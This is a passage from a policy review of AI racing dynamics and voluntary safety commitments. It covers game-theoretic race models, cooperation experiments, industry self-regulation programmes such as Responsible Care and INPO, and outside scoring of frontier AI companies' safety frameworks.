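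A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company could have high enmity without malice, for example if it thought second place worthless or trusted nobody else with the technology.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then avoids the loss *e*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Trimming stops paying when the two effects balance:

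$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with *s* capped at 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Safety falls as teams join because a team that will probably lose bears little of the risk it adds.

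When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. When everybody's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team would have to cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without losing its lead.

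With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Extra teams can lower it, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be weak. Surprisingly, the risk also generally rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. However, when skill matters little (low *μ*) and enmity is low (low *e*), it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. The risk was never higher when teams knew no capabilities at all than in either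 of those cases.

The expression Δ/*e* formalizes the view that a leader can use part of its lead for safety. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it can maintain a safety level of 0.3, and if enmity halves, it can maintain 0.6. Askell and colleagues also note that the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when the gap behind it is large. A promise to halt at a threshold is thus more believable from a developer that is well ahead. But the lead shrinks as more teams compete, and in this model it averages a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. The developer that most needs to stop also may not be the one in front.

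### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of a slowdown by one of three laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing to use for making its AI more capable. When the laboratories race, each devotes 50% to this, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lengthens to 69 months and the probability falls to 6%.

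If one laboratory adopts the rule's pace by itself, the other two ease off only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, though a company that believed these figures might still think it well worth having. About 14 of the 18 points come from nearly eliminating the slow laboratory's own contribution to the danger, and the other four come from its rivals' response. But Gan's formulas imply that the slow laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize falls from a third to about 1%.

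In this model, a racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if doing so cuts the cumulative hazard (roughly, the expected number of catastrophes) by at least 0.083. Under a rule common to all three laboratories, a cut of 0.0025 would justify the same delay. Most of the difference arises because the laboratories are competing for the prize, and the rest because each counts only its own share of the losses that its speed imposes on all three.

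A threshold's effect also depends on what it requires developers to do. In Gan's model, if all three laboratories had to raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would race harder, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, will slow the race. Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

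### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In Gan's model, laboratories choose their speed once and cannot react to one another. Real developers can react, which changes what a promise can achieve. Suppose each company in the first payoff table promises to hold back for as long as the other does. A company that cheats unnoticed still gets 97.3. If its rival notices at once and races too, the cheating company gets 54.4, less than the 59 from keeping its promise. Cheating therefore gives a lower payoff on average than keeping the promise once the chance of prompt notice exceeds 89%. If the risk of a setback is 40% instead of 20%, that threshold falls to 43%.

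Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work this out for two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Nothing can go wrong while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. What happens depends on *λ*, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

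- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, which means moving only as fast as safety knowledge does.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable, and unconditional racing is not, since a firm would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never did.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *g*, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, rises to 0.9, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

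The middle range is a stag hunt, and one firm cannot end a race there by slowing down temporarily. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. But if both firms promise to keep to the safe pace until one departs from it, and to race for ever after that, neither gains by departing. Self-interested firms in this range can therefore slow down together without government intervention.

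Of the recent models, this one gives the best theoretical support for voluntary coordination, but only under certain conditions. The promise has to start early, because firms prefer to keep racing once capability is too far ahead of safety. The model also assumes only two firms, so neither has to work out which of several rivals cheated. And each firm must see what the other is doing soon enough to respond.

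Many actual commitments are conditional in a looser sense. OpenAI's competitor clause, like the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, lets the company do less if rivals press ahead. This limits the risk to a careful company and may make it willing to promise more. For the clause to work like the promise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company would also have to convince rivals that it will wait if they do. When there are many developers, a single careless one can release all the others from their promises. The public calls in 2026 for a joint slowdown were partly attempts to get the leading companies to act at the same time.

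### What an announced crossing tells a rival

Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm whose progress stays hidden until it deploys a model can build a lead that its rival's later response will not erase. When the danger is in the middle range and the maximum hazard is low enough, restraint lasts only if progress stays hidden for less than a certain time.

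The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how cautious they can be. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect cheating. A developer that announces it has crossed a threshold may therefore speed up the race by showing the others how close the competition is, but if they have agreed to slow down, the announcement helps them check on each other.

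An announcement probably matters most for an unreleased model, since rivals can test a released one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. An evaluator might also be able to confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing exactly what its best model can do, which would limit the danger Armstrong and his co-authors describe.

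In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its research at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. By contrast, announcing only that a model has crossed a line gives rivals a reason to hurry without removing the announcer's lead.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

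*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares voluntary commitments with punishment for everyone who takes risks. It simulates 100 developers who meet in pairs to race for a prize. Successful strategies spread because developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. Before a race, the two developers can agree to act safely. A developer that breaks the agreement may suffer a sanction that slows its progress. If its partner imposes the sanction, the partner loses some speed too.

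Developers can follow five strategies:

- join the agreement and keep it, without punishing a partner who breaks it;
- join, keep it and punish a partner who breaks it;
- join and then cut corners;
- decline to join and cut corners openly;
- decline to join but act safely anyway.

Developers who join and keep the agreement promise caution only if their partner also signs. They cut corners when the partner won't sign, so a developer that stays out can't exploit their caution.

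If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the developers as a group do better by taking risks when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, safe behavior spreads without intervention. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off acting safely, but risk-taking spreads. When developers can make voluntary commitments, those who openly take risks prevail at low risk. Developers who punish broken agreements prevail in the lower part of the middle range, and developers who act safely without an agreement prevail when the risk is high. Punishing all risk-taking suppresses it even below 33%, where the group would have gained from it. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but it would have to know the risk in advance, which is hard for a new technology.

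Voluntary commitment therefore does better than blanket punishment when the regulator cannot tell how dangerous a race is and those who break their commitments face effective sanctions. Both conditions matter. When a sanction slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers begin to sign and then cheat. Results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanction instead of the partner. Only the decision to join is voluntary, so the model does not support relying on promises that nobody can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to the model because the company writes the commitment and the state enforces it, although large developers must write one.

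The case against blanket punishment also depends on the model's assumption that in a disaster the risk-taker loses its own winnings and nobody else is harmed. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of disaster can count as worth taking, which might be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product. If it were an epidemic, the public would bear most of the loss, and leaving risk-takers alone would be the better choice in fewer cases, or in none.

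Han and colleagues also compare AI developers with vaccine makers, who cannot collect their prize until an authority has approved the product. An AI developer can usually deploy without approval. Requiring approval makes the prize depend on safety, so a company gains much less from being first with a product it cannot sell.

### Assumed payoffs and single-minded firms

The modellers choose the payoffs, so none of these models shows that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Gan, who calls the calibration illustrative, sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories spend half their computing on research, which makes the race an input to the model. The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from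 69 percentage points to 21.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model gives a player a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, so *W* plays the same role as enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. If second place in the AI market is worth almost as much as first, *W* is small and players have little reason to race, but a modeller can only guess at its size.

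*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that it also simplifies by making its two players identical and having safety knowledge grow at a rate neither controls. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances by itself. In practice, developers do much of the safety research, partly on their newest models, so a pause might slow that research as well as the growth of the danger.

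The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker with a single goal. A real developer has investors who want growth, engineers who may resign, and a chief executive who may be more or less worried than the board. A capability threshold could change the balance among them without changing any payoff in the tables, by giving cautious staff a date on which to object. Askell and colleagues assume profit-seeking firms only as a worst case, which they find implausible, and they warn that expecting companies to behave this way can lead them to do so. In the second payoff table, a company that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back will hold back itself, but it will race if it comes to believe that companies always race and lowers the figure to 30%.

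## Pledges without penalties: laboratory games and industry programmes

Economists have tested ideas like these by paying people to play similar games. The experimenter sets the payoffs and assigns players to different rules, so a difference in behaviour probably comes from the rules. But the players are mostly students with a few tens of euros at stake. Studies of voluntary programmes in industry look at firms with much more to lose, but those firms chose whether to join, so it is hard to tell what the programme changed.

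### Reaching a target together

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

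A player who contributed an equal share of the target paid €20 and had €20 left. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only the 90% version therefore gave groups a strong financial reason to reach the target, and only five of its ten groups did. One group in ten succeeded at 50%, and none did at 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version and then gave players unequal starting sums, also says that most groups in the original experiment failed.

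Those players knew exactly how much they needed to raise and how likely they were to lose their money if they didn't, whereas AI developers don't know the equivalent of either.

### Not knowing where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that players still cooperated when they did not know how bad a catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to contribute to avoid it.

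Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran another experiment to find out how much of the second kind of uncertainty a group can tolerate. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15. In one version, the number needed was fixed at 150. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after the players had made their choices.

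Suppose the range is *w* chips wide and everyone else is contributing enough to reach the top of it. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, a gain of €0.95. This raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*, at an expected cost of 15/*w* euros. Contributing the chip is therefore worthwhile if

$$\frac{15}{w} \ge 0.95, \quad\text{which gives}\quad w \le 15.8$$

On the safe side of this dividing line, the game is a stag hunt, in which a player does well to contribute if the others do. Beyond it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The players behaved much as the formula predicts:

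| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escape. Only one of the 30 groups in the last three rows reduced its risk, by 7%.

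The last column is the most relevant to AI companies' promises. All the players made non-binding pledges under the same rules. Nearly everyone kept their word when the danger line was certain, but fewer than one in five did when it was very uncertain. In the questionnaire afterwards, players who knew roughly where the line was said they had mainly used pledges to signal what they would do. The others said they had mainly used them to get other players to contribute more.

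A developer that sets a capability threshold is guessing where serious danger begins. If danger could begin almost anywhere over a wide range, each small step forward probably does no harm, and a developer under competitive pressure can always take one more. Better drafting does not solve this problem, because even if OpenAI defined its Critical level so precisely that no two engineers disagreed about it, nobody would know whether disaster begins just above that level or far beyond it.

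The same formula gives defenders of voluntary thresholds some support, because the width that players can tolerate grows with the size of the loss. With a loss of €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from 15.8 to about 105, and all five versions of the game would be on the safe side of it. If developers feared a catastrophe enough, they might hold back despite great uncertainty. But the formula uses the loss that a developer believes it would suffer itself, and an optimistic developer may believe that loss is small.

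Better tests of dangerous capabilities would narrow the range, though perhaps not by enough. Narrowing it from 100 chips to 30 did not save any group in the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about early warnings of climate tipping points, which can fail altogether, raise false alarms or come too late to act on. Even so, an uncertain threshold seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

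When uncertainty is too large for fear of the catastrophe to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend deliberate enforcement. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which uses trade restrictions. But in a later experiment, reported in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), they found that tying cooperation to trade could help or hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from each.

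### Reviewing each other's pledges

Under the Paris climate agreement, each country sets its own target and others review its progress. AI safety frameworks are designed similarly, but their main reviewers are outside researchers and journalists. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this kind of design on 195 students in groups of five in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*.

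Each group had 100 chips, 25 cheap and 75 expensive. With 50 chips or fewer in the pot, every player was sure to lose €20. The risk fell steadily with each extra chip and reached zero at 100. The group chose a target, the players announced individual pledges, and then they contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

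In every version, players pledged less than the target on average and contributed less than they had pledged. Reviews raised the targets and, through them, the pledges, but had much less effect on contributions. Review worked best when grades came at the end and players knew throughout that their peers would judge all their conduct. Contributions were then 19% higher than with no review, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. The difference was of only borderline statistical significance, though it would be a substantial benefit if real. The other two kinds of review did not significantly increase contributions.

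High pledges were necessary for a good result but did not guarantee one. Almost everyone who pledged little gave little, but players who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. A few free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg defined as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, did great damage. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider between them, while the six that failed completely averaged 1.66 each. The other players saw this and cut their own contributions in the second stage. A competitor clause allows a developer to respond to a careless rival in the same way.

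Players also gave themselves better grades than their peers gave them (2.4 against 3.6 in the version with grades at the end). This is a small piece of evidence against letting developers judge their own compliance.

Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews did harm, and they recommend combining reviews with other measures instead of dropping them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although committed free riders ignored the messages.

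### Adding a penalty

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players punish free riders. The 112 students played in groups of four. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

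The students played ten rounds under these rules and ten more in which they could see what each member had contributed and assign punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. The punisher paid one token for a single point, rising to 30 tokens for ten points. Some sessions began with punishment and others without it. The groups stayed together in some sessions, while in others the experimenters reshuffled them after every round.

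Without punishment, contributions fell to an average of 3.2 tokens by the final round in the stable groups and 1.9 in the reshuffled ones. With punishment, the final averages were 18.2 and 12.3, and 82.5% of players in the stable groups contributed everything they had in the final round. Contributions jumped in the first round with punishment and dropped in the first round after it was removed. Players most heavily punished those whose contributions were furthest below the average, even though a purely selfish player would never pay to punish anyone.

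So the first groups failed despite their members' goodwill. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) explain that contributions usually decline because many people are willing to cooperate if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others. If everyone aims a little below the average, the average keeps falling. Punishment stops this by giving people a reason not to undercut the rest.

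The experiment strongly supports penalties, but it does not show that a government must impose them, since the punishers were fellow players. Unlike AI developers, these players knew exactly what everyone had contributed and could fine a free rider directly. A developer may not know for months that a rival has trained a model past a threshold, and American antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

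### Responsible Care

The chemical industry ran into that antitrust problem when it set up Responsible Care in 1989. Accidents in the 1980s had damaged the industry's reputation, especially the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required every member to adopt a code with more than 100 management practices.

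The code required companies to have certain procedures but didn't specify how much they should cut their pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

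Supporters of such a programme expect it to work through embarrassment, changing norms and the spread of good practice. Karnofsky makes much the same case for Anthropic's policy. Sceptics expect companies to join for the reputation and then do little. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad, membership can even help a dirty company hide.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on about 1,500 chemical companies with 3,606 plants, using the toxic releases the plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

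Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and sector. A simple comparison of pollution levels would have made the programme look bad even if it worked. King and Lenox instead looked at how fast companies improved, and used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between companies. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

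The study has two weaknesses. Fixed effects can't correct for companies that joined because they expected trouble in the next few years. And if Responsible Care pushed the whole industry to improve, for instance because members audited their suppliers, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the benefit. Still, if the programme had worked well, its members should have done at least somewhat better than non-members.

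AI safety frameworks closely resemble such programmes. In both cases, companies facing public distrust wrote down procedures, chose their own targets and reported on themselves. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The main difference is the number of companies. A poor performer among 160 members can go unnoticed, but journalists and researchers closely watch the three or four leading AI developers, which ought to make embarrassment more effective.

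### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Participation was voluntary, and there was no penalty for missing the targets. Industry reached the 50% target a year early. However, the agency measured the cuts from 1988, so the total included reductions made before the programme began.

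Researchers disagree about how much the 33/50 programme reduced releases. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) modelled which chemical firms would join, then estimated that participation had cut releases by about 28%. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) concluded that the decline mostly continued an earlier trend. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found that members polluted less and that regulators later inspected them less often. If companies joined partly to be inspected less, some of the programme's effect depended on the regulator's power to inspect.

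Morgenstern and Pizer (2007) collected evaluations of voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan in *Reality Check*. The evaluators estimated what participants would have done anyway, using matched non-participants, statistical models of who joins, or forecasts. Most of the effects they found were modest, at around 5%, and Morgenstern and Pizer doubted that such programmes suit problems that require major changes in behaviour.

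A 5% cut in pollution is worth having. AI safeguards can also improve by degrees, and a voluntary threshold might well lead to slightly better monitoring or security. A halt is a much larger change in behaviour, and these evaluations contain no evidence that a voluntary programme would cause one.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists once halted promising research without a law requiring it. In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert DNA from viruses that might cause cancer. Some of the signatories had been planning such work. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied until February 1975,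 when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that varied with the risk.

The letter carried no penalty, but it was written by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the funder of much of the field's work, to draw up rules. Biologists who ignored the committee could expect its members to review their grant applications and papers. Secret work would also have brought little reward, since academic scientists gain credit by publishing. The pause was also a light burden, as it covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months.

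In 1976 the NIH made its safety guidelines a condition of funding. The next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a group at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The team used a type of DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said afterwards that they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. This single breach of a technical rule apparently did no harm, but it came when the field had begun to look competitive.

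### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, inspect and rate each site roughly every two years. Chief executives attend a private meeting where they learn, in front of their peers, how their plants compare.

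INPO can embarrass a bad operator, and a poor rating can also cost the operator money because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay for a serious accident at any plant, and another accident might have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO also has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants and can close them. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. Each time, the commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

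American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The commission tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement is due to INPO. INPO and the commission together still missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

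### What AI developers could copy

The moratorium came faster than any legislature could have acted. A few leading AI researchers could publish a similar letter tomorrow, and their employers might well agree to avoid one narrow, alarming kind of experiment for a few months. A long halt to training would be much harder to arrange this way, because AI companies get their money from investors who want growth, and they can profit from a secret model by using it themselves.

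INPO is closer to the AI industry in one respect, since its members are also a small number of rich companies that one disaster could ruin. But in 1979 most of them were regional monopolies. A utility in Ohio lost no customers to one in Georgia by teaching it how to run a reactor safely, or by closing a plant for repairs while the other kept running. An AI developer that pauses may lose customers to its rivals within weeks, and the safety methods it shares may reveal how its models work.

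In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, of the Tuck School of Business, writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and on impartial checks of compliance. The industry testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in 2026 could provide the checks. Disciplining members would be harder, because antitrust law would limit what they could do to one another. INPO could take a bad report on a nuclear plant to an agency with the power to close it. A testing body could do the same with a dangerous model only if a government first gave some agency the power to stop it.

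## Studies that score company frameworks and promises

AI companies face only a weak form of the impartial checks that King recommends. A few outside groups grade the companies' frameworks and promises, using public documents and sometimes a questionnaire. These groups cannot inspect a laboratory or penalise a company that scores badly.

### What the frameworks promise

All nine frameworks in which METR found capability thresholds also describe safeguards the company will apply at those thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the same twelve frameworks as METR in much more detail. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we may" scores lower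 than "we will". One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more reviewed the results.

Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from whichever rival had written it would score 54%, so low scores don't simply mean that the criteria ask for the impossible. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.)

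No framework scored above 50% for spelling out its safeguards against misuse, and frameworks tend to give less detail at higher levels of danger. G42 describes these safeguards in detail for its three lower levels but not for the fourth. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere list safeguards without specifying which apply at which level. The response at the highest threshold matters most, and outsiders can't judge it in advance if the company hasn't written it down. Companies can reasonably reply that they don't yet know what will work against abilities no model has.

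Promises to halt development are hard to count. METR finds conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, including NVIDIA's, which mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but not in xAI's. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, rate xAI's policy on halting development among the four firmest, with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each of the four scored 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less, although xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

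Stelling and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that judge risk or safeguards partly by what other developers' models can do or how well those developers protect them, but neither study gives a total for such clauses. Meta promises to stop if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so on a plain reading the promise lapses once somebody else's model enables the same attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has defended this sort of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

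The table gives the clauses of six other developers as they stood in December 2025.

| Developer | Promise if safeguards fall short | Limits of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Continue only if it assesses the risk as acceptable | Security can pass by matching that of similar models |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical threshold; no release at the high one | The model must "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack |
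| xAI | Release only if the model answers under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and is dishonest under half the time on a test | A shutdown "may" follow |
| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment | Microsoft judges whether it can "sufficiently mitigate" the risk |
| Amazon | No deployment until it has adequate safeguards | No promise to halt development |
| G42 | Restrict deployment, or pause development if security falls short | Weak safeguards against misuse do not stop development |

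Microsoft's promise is probably the plainest of the six. xAI's is the most precise, but a model that is dishonest 49% of the time would pass its honesty test, so a precise threshold can still be lenient.

Some of these clauses have probably changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) says Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Its reviewers think that Meta has retreated from its commitment to pause and that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its own commitment.

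Even a strong clause does not settle who will judge whether the company has kept it. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

### Revised wording and the release of Grok 4

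Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost points. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated AI research had been a substantial acceleration from the 2020–2024 pace of progress, for example a doubling. The new version replaces this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure. It also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models, which the old version did not allow.

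Between February and August 2025, xAI changed its wording on certain actions from "would" to "may". It dropped a commitment to have outside experts attack its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances with a statement that it "may notify" them.

Such edits don't prove that either company became less careful, since a company may learn that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules. But neither company published a clear explanation, so outsiders couldn't tell what had happened. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally.

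In one case, outsiders could compare a company's framework with what the company did. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework from February contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

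xAI could say that a draft binds nobody, and the timing doesn't reveal why it removed the thresholds. Still, a developer had published a line and its model had crossed that line, yet the model came out and the line disappeared. On the evidence available, the threshold did not restrain xAI.

The case also shows that a score for a company's text is weak evidence of its conduct. The August framework earned 75% for its promise to publish information about risks, the joint highest score of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they score what companies write, they may overrate a company that promises a lot and does little, and underrate one that takes great care but publishes few details.

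### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included having experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and marking AI-generated audio and images. Nobody set up a system to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

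In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

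The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied just as widely between commitments:

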